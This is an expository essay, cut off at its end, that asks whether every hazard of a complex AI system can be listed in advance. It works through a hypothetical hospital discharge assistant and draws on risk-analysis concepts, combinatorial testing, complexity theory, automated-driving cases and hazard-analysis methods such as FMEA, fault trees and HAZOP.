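# Can every hazard of a complex AI system be identified in advance?

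## What hazard identification is and what "exhaustive" could mean

Hazard identification is the attempt to list, before a system goes into use, the ways it could cause harm. Engineers do it for reactors, aircraft and medical devices. AI developers now do it too, often because a regulator or customer expects it. Much of the later safety work starts from this list. The team estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is, then decides what to do about it.

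A simple argument suggests that no list of a complex AI system's hazards can ever be complete. The system's behaviour is uncertain, and that uncertainty has more possible effects than anyone could write down. So nobody can find all the risks, and therefore nobody can deal with them all one by one.

The law generally requires developers to identify only the risks they could reasonably foresee, but the argument is about whether identifying every risk is possible. Its premise is hard to dispute, since the number of combinations grows very fast even in a modest system. The first inference is weaker. It holds if identifying a risk means writing down each separate chain of events, but risk analysts have usually meant something looser.

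### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital installs a discharge assistant. It is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. It reads a patient's record, looks up drug information, and drafts the discharge letter and medication order. A clinician approves or changes the order.

An 81-year-old woman is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. She takes a blood thinner whose dose depends on how well her kidneys work, and her kidney function declines during her stay. The new test result enters the record as a scanned page that the software cannot read, so the assistant uses last month's result and drafts a prescription for her usual dose. The clinician, at the end of a long shift, approves it. The patient takes the tablets at home for nine days and then has a serious bleed.

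The bleed is the *harm*, which means injury or damage to people, property, rights or society. The *hazard* is the approved order for too high a dose, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Another patient might take the same tablets and be fine, or the family doctor might spot the mistake on the second day. The *scenario* is the whole chain, from the scanned page through the wrong order to the bleed.

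*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for product safety, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The European Union's AI Act has nearly the same definition, as *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out. Writers agree less on what "hazard" means. Many use it for any source of danger, and in that sense the assistant itself is the hazard. The narrower sense, in which the hazard is a wrong order, is more useful for making a list because a person can look for a wrong order and stop it.

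Suppose a pharmacist compares every order for a blood thinner with the patient's latest kidney test. She catches most of the overdoses, and the risk that remains, which never reaches zero, is the *residual risk*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, express this as a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards. Their example is the ocean, which is a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. They count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't. On that view, identifying a hazard lowers the risk a little, even before anyone builds another safeguard.

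### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even with complete knowledge. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. Both enter the discharge assistant at every stage.

The record may be out of date, which is a matter of ignorance because someone could open the scanned page or repeat the test. Even repeated blood tests vary a little from one sample to the next, and that variation is chance. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same record can produce a correct draft one time and a wrong one the next. The developer could learn how often wrong drafts turn up, and for which patients, by running more cases. Ignorance and chance are harder to separate with the clinician. A phone call at the wrong moment is bad luck, but someone could measure the share of bad orders that clinicians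 at this hospital let through. Who falls ill on the ward tonight is a matter of chance, but someone could find out whether the staff there write doses in a shorthand that never appeared in the developer's tests.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. If a coin is tossed 10,000 times, the share of heads is a *frequency*, which anyone can check. Before the tosses, a person can only have a degree of belief about that share. Kaplan and Garrick call this degree of belief a *probability*. For the assistant, the frequency might be the number of overdoses in 10,000 approved orders. If a developer is 90 per cent sure that this number is below five, that 90 per cent is a probability about a frequency. More testing narrows the developer's belief, but the frequency changes only if somebody changes the system or the way the hospital uses it.

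More is unknown about learned models than about designed machines. The engineer of an infusion pump chose each part for a purpose, and can go through the parts asking what happens when each one fails. In a language model, an optimisation procedure fits the internal settings to data, without anyone choosing a purpose for each one. As Touzet and colleagues explain, this leaves developers without a blueprint of the internal logic from which to predict behaviour. AI also has a short track record, outside researchers often cannot get access to the models, and observing a system in the laboratory does not establish what it will do elsewhere.

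Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) make a similar distinction in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*. They think a developer might be able to identify the malfunctions and misuses of a system that follows explicit symbolic rules in a controlled setting, and estimate their probabilities. This is much harder for general-purpose models, because they can do tasks that nobody trained them for. Even when a misuse is easy to foresee, such as tricking a model into writing malware, developers may have no sound way to estimate its probability before large-scale release. The discharge assistant is a somewhat easier case than their examples. The model inside it is general-purpose, but the hospital gives it one job, so the developer has fewer uses to imagine, though still no blueprint of the model.

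### Risk as a list

To say what a complete list would be, one needs a definition of risk that contains a list. Kaplan and Garrick supplied one. Asking about the risk of some course of action, they argued, means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. For the discharge assistant the beginning of such a set might look like this, with invented figures:

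| Scenario | Likelihood per 10,000 discharges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Old kidney result, blood thinner dose too high | 2 | Serious bleed |
| Letter leaves out a follow-up appointment | 40 | Late treatment |
| Letter contains another patient's history | 1 | Breach of privacy, perhaps wrong treatment |
| Everything else | ? | ? |

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance, and a hospital would want to know which of the two it faced. Where the likelihood is uncertain, they replace the single number pᵢ with a curve pᵢ(φᵢ), which spreads belief over the possible values of the frequency φᵢ. The curve is wider when the frequency is less certain.

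They also noted that each sᵢ is a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The categories should not overlap, or the same event would count twice.

### The row for everything else

The last row of the table was their answer to a complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. In their paraphrase, the critic says that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the analysis is incomplete no matter how careful the analysts were. He worries about the scenarios nobody thought of.

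Kaplan and Garrick accept this point but deny that it is a reason not to build reactors, because every alternative has an unfinished list too. In the hospital, the alternative is tired doctors writing discharge letters themselves, and nobody has listed all the ways that can go wrong. This is a fair reply to someone who would ban the assistant merely because its list is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the two lists are equally incomplete. Hospitals have used doctors' letters for a very long time, so most of the common problems have presumably come up already.

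Second, they added one more category, s₍N+1₎, defined as every scenario not otherwise on the list. The analyst then has to give it a probability, and always has some evidence to use, because any scenario that had already happened would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. The analyst starts with some belief about how frequent surprises are, then works out how probable a clean record would be at each possible frequency. Suppose the assistant has handled 1,000 discharges without a surprise. If surprises really came once in 100 discharges, the chance of such a run would be about 4 in 100,000, so the analyst can practically rule out that frequency. If they came once in 10,000, the chance would be about 90 per cent, so the clean record is almost no evidence against that frequency.

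All this assumes that someone would notice. If a patient bleeds three weeks later in another town, people may never connect the bleeding to the letter, and the record then wouldn't show the harm.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, take another route to the number. They start from a belief about the total probability of failure, P_T, and compare it with the probability that the listed causes account for, P_K. If known and unknown causes are independent, the unknown ones contribute

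P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the total, P_T, is 0.3 and the known part is 0.1, the unknown part is about 0.22, more than twice the known part. The method needs an estimate of P_T from a source other than the list. For rockets, that source is the launch record. The best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than once in 500. A hospital with one of the first discharge assistants would have no such history, so its P_T would be closer to a guess.

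Even if we had a good number for the last row, the third column would still be empty, because nobody knows what the damage would be or where to put a check.

### Listing scenarios and listing classes

The extra row makes the list "logically complete", in Kaplan and Garrick's phrase, but only because it stands for whatever the named rows leave out. It is harder to say whether the named rows alone could cover everything.

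*Scenario-level completeness* would mean listing every possible scenario. The critic is right that nobody can write such a list. For the discharge assistant, the kidney result might sit in a scanned page, arrive in unfamiliar units, or belong to a patient with the same surname, and each of these cases varies further with who was on duty and what the patient did next. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, called completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible" for the branching diagrams of failures that such studies use.

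*Class-level completeness* is a weaker standard. A hazard class is a group of scenarios that pass through the same kind of hazard, whatever their causes. A list is complete at this level when every possible scenario falls into some class on it, even though most scenarios aren't listed individually. The idea relies on the fact that branches beginning with different initiating events can arrive at the same end state, so an analyst can also start from that state and trace the branches leading to it. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) shows this in a diagram. The scanned page, the unfamiliar units and the shared surname can all lead to an approved order with too high a dose, and the pharmacist who compares the dose with the kidney test doesn't need to know which of them happened.

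For the medication order, we can show that no class is missing because an order has a fixed form. Suppose each line gives a patient, a drug, a dose, a route, a timing and a duration. Whatever the cause, an order that differs from the one the patient should have had must contain a wrong entry in at least one of those six places, lack a line or have an extra one.

The letter is free prose and has no such fixed places. Some harms also involve neither document, for instance if the assistant sends a patient's details outside the hospital when it looks up a drug. So a claim of class-level completeness needs a boundary. "Complete for the contents of the medication order" can be defended, but "complete for the discharge assistant" needs much more argument.

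A team can easily achieve class-level completeness by making the classes very broad. "The assistant does something harmful" covers every case, but it is equivalent to a catch-all row. A useful class is narrow enough that someone could detect or block its members. Even "wrong dose" is rather broad, since it covers both a doubled dose of a vitamin and a doubled dose of a blood thinner, and a team would probably want to split it by drug.

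Still, this shows that the first inference does not hold in general, because endless scenarios can fall into a short, complete list of classes. Whether a whole AI system has such a list depends on the system and on where one draws the boundary.

### What the model leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the chances of accidents from a model of how a plant can fail. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The hospital faces *parameter uncertainty* if it has the right model but doesn't know how often clinicians overlook an overdose. It faces *model uncertainty* if experts disagree about whether to treat those oversights as independent or as clustered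 on busy nights. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns contributions to risk that the model leaves out.

Analysts knowingly leave some of these out. A nuclear plant may have no earthquake analysis, its analysts may have skipped accidents during shutdown, or no method may exist for analyzing a particular effect. Drouin and colleagues suggest either extending the model or doing a bounding analysis, which makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing part and checks whether it could matter even under those assumptions. A hospital that left children out of its analysis could study them, or assume that every child's order is wrong and see how much harm could follow.

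Neither remedy works for omissions that nobody has recognised, so the guidance relies on other methods for them, such as safety margins. But "nobody" usually means nobody on the team, and someone else may know about the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have called his mailbox perfectly safe because he didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in it. Those people knew about the danger, just as a ward pharmacist may know about the shorthand that the developer has never seen. The developer can find out with little effort by asking her.

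It is hard to say how much is typically missing. Lewis and colleagues thought the sensible test was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to the overall risk. They called a contribution significant if it changed that risk by a factor of two or more. They disagreed about whether the reactor study met this test. Some judged that unidentified accident sequences would add at most a small multiple to its estimate. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and one member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could give such confidence for anything as complex as a nuclear plant.

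Early in the Space Shuttle programme, Everett and Dezfuli report, its risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the risk that eventually came to light. The risks that such assessments miss, they write, typically involve organisational problems, or interactions between parts that have little to do with the parts' intended functions. In the Columbia accident, for example, insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured the edge of a wing. The Shuttle was also a designed machine, which should be easier to analyse than a learned model. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) recalculated the risk at each stage of thirty years of flights, using what NASA had learned since. The risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, and the large reductions came only after accidents such as Challenger and Columbia had revealed the main sources of risk.

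## Counting the possible effects

The critic of the Reactor Safety Study called the true list of scenarios infinite, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Even a crude description of the discharge assistant has more cases than any team could go through.

### Conditions, branches and interactions

Suppose ten things about a discharge affect what the assistant drafts: the patient's age, kidney function and number of medicines, the format of the latest test result, the length of the record, the language of the notes, the ward, the time of day, the clinician's experience and the version of the drug database. Give each of these factors four levels. Kidney function, for instance, might be normal, slightly reduced, poor or failing. Any level of one factor can occur together with any level of the others, so the numbers multiply. With k factors of v levels each, the number of combinations is

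N = vᵏ

For the assistant, 10 factors with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A tester who spent a minute on each combination would need about two years without a break. With 15 factors, there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, and the same tester would need more than 2,000 years.

A combination of conditions is only a starting point, and what happens next is uncertain at every stage. Say a discharge has six stages. The assistant reads the record, picks out the test results that matter, looks up the drug and drafts the order. Then the clinician reviews the order and the pharmacy dispenses the tablets. Each stage can go right, go wrong or not happen in time. With b outcomes at each of s stages, the number of paths is

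P = bˢ

which gives 3⁶ = 729 paths, and every stage goes right in only one of them. If the hospital follows the patient home and counts ten stages, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Even with six stages, starting from each of the million combinations gives about 764 million cases.

The parts of the system also affect one another. Suppose there are 20 components, counting programs, databases and people. The number of pairs among n components is

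n(n − 1) / 2

which is 190 for the hospital. A team could discuss 190 pairs in a few weeks. But some trouble needs three components or more, such as a scanned page, a drug database without a kidney warning and a tired clinician. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Leaving out the empty group and the single components, the number of groups that could interact is

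2ⁿ − n − 1

or 1,048,555 for 20 components.

All these numbers are upper limits. Some of the paths are impossible, since a pharmacy can't dispense an order that nobody wrote, and most groups of components never interact in a way that matters. Most of the remaining cases are harmless, but there are too many for a team to find out which ones by checking each case.

### Paths that merge

The number of paths triples with every stage, but the number of ways an order can be wrong stays the same. Ignoring finer details, an order after any stage is correct, has the wrong drug, has the wrong dose, or is missing or late. The 59,049 paths through ten stages therefore end in only four states, with an average of almost 15,000 paths to each. Engineers have methods for listing such end states.

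Merging also makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the chance that an order changes state at a stage depends only on its state on arrival. Then an analyst needs 4 × 4 = 16 probabilities for each stage, or 160 for ten stages, instead of one for each of the 59,049 paths.

That assumption often fails. A dose ten times too high looks odd to almost any clinician, but a dose that was correct last month looks normal. The chance of catching a wrong dose therefore depends partly on what caused the error. The analyst can split "wrong dose" into plausible-looking and implausible-looking doses, which makes the model more accurate but adds another state.

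### Testing combinations in few runs

Testers can cut down the number of conditions with a *covering array*. This is a table of test runs in which every combination of levels for any two factors appears at least once. Larger arrays do the same for any three factors, or any four. Here is an array for pairs, with four yes-or-no conditions from the hospital:

| Run | Latest result is a scan | Takes a blood thinner | Over 80 | Clinician at end of long shift |
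|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

There are 16 complete combinations, but these five runs include all four pairings of yes and no for any two columns. Five runs are enough because each one tests six pairs at once. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, five is the smallest number of runs that can cover every pairing.

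The patient with the bleed met all four conditions, but no run has "yes" in every column. If the overdose got through only when all four held, these tests would miss it.

With more factors, the reduction in tests becomes very large. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 151 tests cover every combination of any three factors when there are ten factors with four levels each, as in the hospital's million combinations. Random testing would need more than 900 tests to do the same. For ten yes-or-no factors, 13 tests cover every combination of any three, compared with 1,024 tests to cover every combination of all ten.

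The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log k, where t is the number of factors whose combinations the array must cover. Adding factors therefore adds few tests. Going from 10 to 15 factors multiplies the number of complete combinations by 1,024, but the array grows by only about a fifth. Raising t by one multiplies the array's size by roughly v. Finding the smallest possible array is hard, and mathematicians have exact answers only for some cases. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) gives 21 runs as the minimum for covering all pairs among seven four-level factors, which have 16,384 complete combinations.

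### How many conditions a failure needs

An array for triples will include every failure that needs three conditions, but will include one that needs six only by luck. The value of the method therefore depends on how many conditions real failures need. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the failures, two or fewer were enough for 93 per cent, and three or fewer for 98 per cent.

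They compared this with earlier results for other software. Among recalled medical devices, tests of all pairs would have caught 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. One recalled device, described in Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. The web server in these comparisons had more complicated failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value triggered about 40 per cent of them and that almost 90 per cent needed three or fewer. No failure in the server or in a web browser needed more than six conditions.

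According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, that limit of six has since held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. The institute therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

The evidence is good for the failures that people have explained. But only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and a failure that needs many conditions is presumably harder to explain. It would also happen less often, so fewer people would report it. The maximum of six could also be too high, because the researchers assumed that more conditions were necessary when a browser or server report was unclear.

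### Whether this carries over to learned models

In ordinary software, the reason for the small numbers is visible in the code. A programmer writes one condition inside another, for example "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and the faulty line runs only when both are true. Programmers probably don't often nest ten conditions this way. A language model contains no such lines. Its draft can depend on many details of the record at once, and a failure can require an unusual combination of them even though no one wrote a rule mentioning that combination. Many of its failures may still need only one condition, such as a scanned page. The NIST figures come from conventional programs, so they can't show how many conditions a language model's failures usually need.

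Kuhn and colleagues also limited their 2004 claim to software whose inputs have a small number of separate values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. Testers usually divide inputs on a continuous scale into groups and assume that if the program handles one value in a group correctly, it will handle the others too. This is reasonable for a kidney result, where a tiny difference should not change the dose, but much less so for a doctor's note. "Hold the blood thinner until Monday" and "no anticoag over w/e" mean nearly the same thing, but the assistant might handle one correctly and misread the other. Nobody knows how to sort all possible notes into groups that a language model will treat alike.

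The nearest thing to an AI system in the 2004 paper is the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It was an expert system, a kind of AI program that reasons from explicit rules. Even in a system of this kind, testing all pairs found only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface, though it found more than 80 per cent of the bugs that made plans incorrect or stopped the system from reaching a plan.

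In practice, testers also need to know the right answer for every run. A pharmacist can supply it for a medication order, but marking a discharge letter takes judgement. And they have to repeat each row because the model's drafts vary from run to run.

Covering arrays are still useful for the hospital. File formats, units, database versions and ward settings have a limited number of values, and conventional software handles many of them before any input reaches the model. The developer can test combinations of these values thoroughly and measure how many of them earlier tests covered. But there is no good basis yet for calling such tests effectively exhaustive for the model itself.

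### What merging hides

Merging helps a team decide where to put a check, since the team can check every dose and ignore the paths. It doesn't help much with preventing wrong doses, because that requires knowing the causes. If the cause is a scanned page, the developer can add software that reads scans, or make the assistant stop when a recent result is missing. If the cause is unfamiliar units, the developer can add a conversion, and if it is a shared surname, a check of the patient's number. Each fix addresses only one of the three causes, so the developer can't choose the right one knowing only that the dose was wrong.

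Whether the pharmacist catches a wrong dose can also depend on what caused it. Suppose her screen shows the latest kidney result that the software could read. Because the software couldn't read the scanned page with the newer result, she compares the dose with last month's number, just as the assistant did, and the order looks correct.

This can change the risk a great deal. Say the assistant drafts a wrong dose in 1 per cent of orders and the pharmacist misses 5 per cent of wrong doses. If her misses are unrelated to the assistant's errors, one order in 2,000 gets past both with a wrong dose. If every error comes from an old result that she also sees, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no pharmacist. A team that had listed only the hazard would have no reason to suspect the difference.

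### Effects that change after release

The counts so far use fixed numbers of factors, stages and components. Writers who apply complexity theory to AI argue that these numbers change once a system is in use, because the system and the people around it keep changing each other.

The hospital assistant's letters become part of the record, which can create a *feedback loop*. If one letter leaves out an allergy, the assistant may read that letter at the next admission and leave the allergy out again. People also adapt to the assistant. A clinician who has approved 500 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully, and doctors may write shorter notes because they expect the assistant to fill in the rest. If 40 hospitals use the same model, one faulty update could send wrong orders to 40 pharmacies on the same morning, and shortages or delays there could cause problems elsewhere. Engineers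 call such a spreading failure a *cascade*.

Most of these changes add new paths to old hazards. A missing allergy, for example, leads to an order for the wrong drug, a hazard already on the list. But a change of use can add a new class of hazard. If nurses begin asking the assistant to answer patients' questions by message, it can give dangerous advice without drafting an order, and a complete list of hazards for medication orders wouldn't include this.

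Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make this argument about AI in general. Their example of feedback is algorithms that predict house prices, where the predictions influence actual prices, which then influence later predictions. Their example of a cascade is a power cut that brings down internet service and so causes further power cuts. In AI, many products rely on the same underlying models, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product that uses it. On these grounds they object to the part of the EU's AI Act that defines systemic risk by "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

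They also argue that developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, to resist AI for several years, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models. This unpredictability matters to the hospital if the developer replaces the model inside the assistant, since the new model may do things that nobody thought to test in the old one.

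The evidence for the separate mechanisms is fairly strong, and enough to show that a list of scenarios can go out of date. The evidence for disasters is weaker. Kolt and colleagues rely on earlier studies and analogies with other fields, and their worst cases are hypothetical, such as a failure in an AI system that controls the water for cooling data centres. They accept that systems with few outside connections probably pose less severe risks. An assistant that drafts orders for one hospital has fewer connections than an AI agent trading on financial markets, though it may have more than its developer assumes.

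Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and rejects the assumption that regulators can list AI's harms in advance. Paz argues that companies adapt to rules, so the rules move harm around instead of removing it. In an invented example, a regulator demands bias audits for high-risk systems, such as those that make hiring decisions. A company then splits its hiring system into several small components, each below the legal threshold. Each component looks acceptable on its own, but together they still discriminate.

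Paz calls this a pattern that people have observed repeatedly, but gives no real example. The invented case also doesn't strongly support the claim that some harms can't be listed in advance. It ends in discrimination, which the regulator had listed at the start. The path to that harm was new, but an audit of the final hiring decisions could have caught it. The case is a good reason to test the whole system as well as its components.

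### Complexity in automated driving

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes how complexity leads to uncertainty in automated driving. It begins with the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people want a system to do and what they have specified. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to take care near a school, but an engineer has to define what "care" means for a car. The gap gets wider when the surroundings are unpredictable, when the system itself is complicated, and when decisions pass from a person who understands the context to a machine that doesn't.

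They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that result. *Specification uncertainty* is about what safe behaviour would be in every situation. For the discharge assistant, doctors may disagree about whether a patient with a high risk of both bleeding and stroke should take a blood thinner, so there is no agreed answer to test against. *Technical uncertainty* is about how the parts will perform, for example when a learned component receives a new kind of input. *Assurance uncertainty* is about whether the argument for the system's safety is sound, and whether it will stay sound as the system and its surroundings change. One kind can lead to another. If the developer can't measure how well the model reads notes, the safety argument that relies on this measurement becomes weaker.

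ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term *triggering condition* for a situation that exposes a weakness in the system, such as lighting that interferes with a camera. Engineers look for these conditions, deal with those they find, and then argue that the unknown ones are unlikely enough to accept. Burton and McDermid write that in complex systems unknown conditions "will inevitably remain", and that the standard gives no guidance on how few are acceptable. They argue that some conditions are complicated combinations of the car's state and its surroundings, which are hard or impossible to predict. This is very plausible given how fast combinations multiply, but they offer a conceptual framework and don't measure how many conditions engineers miss.

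Their definition of a complex system also contains part of the conclusion, because it counts a system as complex if it behaves in ways that people would not predict even from knowledge of its parts and their interactions. Anyone who calls the hospital complex in this sense has already assumed that some of its behaviour will surprise people. Under Herbert Simon's weaker definition from 1962, which Kolt and colleagues quote, it is "not a trivial matter" to work out the properties of a complex system from those of its parts. The hospital surely meets that definition, but a team might still foresee many of its problems with enough work. Burton and McDermid themselves treat the difficulty as a matter of degree. They expect a system that reads traffic signs and warns about speed limits to be easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city.

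One example of such interactions is the accident in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) reviews the official findings. The car's software classified the pedestrian at various moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it restarted its prediction of the pedestrian's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was unavoidable. But the system was designed to suppress braking at that point to avoid reacting to false alarms. The engineers had assumed that the safety driver would take over, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it wouldn't conflict with the system under test.

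Each of these design choices had a reason, and the danger came from the combination. However, a car hitting a pedestrian would be near the top of anyone's list of hazards for automated driving. Uber had failed to deal with a particular way this could happen, and the analysis had the benefit of hindsight.

Burton and colleagues also found a problem before it had caused an accident. On some British motorways, a red X above a lane means drivers must leave it. The rules for automated lane-keeping cars didn't cover this sign or require the cars to be able to change lanes. Human drivers who saw such a car continue under the X might also behave unpredictably. People could spot this in advance by comparing the two sets of rules, so at least some interactions between systems are foreseeable if somebody looks beyond the single car.

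As one remedy, they suggest having the road's own equipment coordinate the cars, but warn that the extra connections would bring new emergent behaviour and new openings for cyberattacks. Safeguards in the hospital have the same drawback. If the hospital installs a program to check doses, its components increase from 20 to 21, the pairs increase from 190 to 210, and the number of possible groups roughly doubles.

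## Listing hazards from the system and from published catalogues

Although no team can work through a million combinations of conditions, a team can work through 20 components, the functions they perform, or the commands that pass between them. The established methods of hazard analysis differ mainly in which of these the team goes through and what it asks about each one. The team can then compare its list of hazards with published catalogues of AI risks.

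### Boundary, losses and hazards

The team starts by deciding what counts as part of the system. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) advises designers to include the accident-related conditions they have some control over. One of his examples is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts criminal activity. A team that counts only the model as the system can test its forecasts for bias. But officers may make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests can become training data for the next model. The team will consider this only if it counts police practice as part of the system.

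If the hospital drew its boundary around the language model, it would leave out the program that reads documents, where the 81-year-old patient's overdose began. It would also leave out the clinician, the pharmacist and the family doctor who receives the letter. The hospital doesn't control the family doctor, but it controls what the letter contains and when it goes out. Dobbe adds that designers rarely control every condition that leads to an accident. He argues that a complete analysis also has to cover the surrounding institutions, which for the hospital would include the managers who decide how many clinicians work at night.

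Next, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and asks which states of the system could lead to each one. For the discharge assistant, the beginning of the answer might look like this:

| Loss | Hazards that could lead to it |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured | An approved order differs from the one the patient should have; the letter gives the next doctor false information |
| Private information gets out | The letter reaches the wrong person; a patient's details leave the hospital during a drug lookup |
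| Treatment is delayed | The order or the letter isn't ready when the patient goes home |

Dobbe, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, counts a state as a hazard only if the system should never be in it. Any prescription for a blood thinner carries some danger, but the hospital has to write such prescriptions, so "the patient has an order for a blood thinner" doesn't belong on the list of hazards.

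The team then has to find out how each hazard could come about. This step is most of the work, and the methods differ in how it is done.

### Starting from the components

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the team divides the system into components and writes down what each one is for. It then asks how each component could fail, why, and what would happen to the rest of the system. For example, the hospital's document reader is supposed to turn every page of the record into text. It could fail by returning nothing for a scanned page. The assistant would then use an older result, and the order might contain too high a dose.

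Many teams also score each failure. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, use scales from 1 to 5 for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Multiplying the three scores gives a result between 1 and 125. Suppose the hospital gives the unread scan 5 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, for a total of 40. A letter that leaves out a follow-up appointment might get 3, 5 and 3, for a total of 45, so it would rank above the unread scan despite being less severe. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about multiplying probability by consequence applies here too. In the car system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed, an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors had a severity of 5 but scored only 15 overall, because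 they rated the attack as very improbable.

FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it can miss an accident that needs two. Teams often combine it with a *fault tree*, which starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen, and an "or" gate joins alternatives. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump can fail in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of failures that stop the supply. Each pair is a *minimal cut set*, a group of events that is just enough to cause the unwanted one.

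For an overdose that gets past the clinician, let S be the unread scan, U unfamiliar units and N a shared surname. The clinician might miss the error because of tiredness, T, or an interruption, I. Writing "or" as a plus and "and" as a multiplication gives

overdose = (S + U + N) × (T + I)

which expands into six pairs. But suppose the clinician's screen also shows the old kidney result when the newer one is a scan. Then S belongs in the second bracket as well. Since "S and S" is the same as S, the scan becomes a cut set by itself, and the clinician's review gives no protection against it. The tree makes this easy to see, provided that somebody knew what the screen shows and put S in both places.

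Both methods are hard to apply to a language model because it has no parts with known purposes for the analyst to go through. "The model writes a wrong dose" is a valid entry, but the team can't tell from it when this will happen.

### Guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from what each part of the system is meant to do. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s. A team of five or six people usually meets with a leader and applies a fixed set of guide words to each intended function, asking how reality could deviate from the intention. For the function "read the patient's latest kidney result", the deviations might be:

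| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The assistant reads no kidney result |
| More, less | It reads 9.0 as 90, or 90 as 9.0 |
| Part of | It reads the number without the unit |
| As well as | It reads two results that disagree |
| Other than | It reads last month's result, or another patient's |
| Early | It reads the record an hour before the laboratory sends the new result |

A guide word that seems pointless for one function can help identify a hazard in another. "Reverse" makes little sense for reading a test result, but for looking up a drug, where information should flow into the hospital, it suggests that patient details could flow out.

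The method depends heavily on the people taking part. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that the sessions are so tiring that teams are advised to meet for only half a day at a time. Early comparisons with other methods showed that HAZOP represents human error and organisational failure poorly. Because the team examines one section of a plant after another, it can also miss events that affect several sections at once. The consultancy Primatech recommends adding "global nodes", where the team considers how events such as floods or power cuts would affect the whole process. In the hospital, one such event might be a night when the record system is down and every ward goes back to paper.

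### One action through four questions

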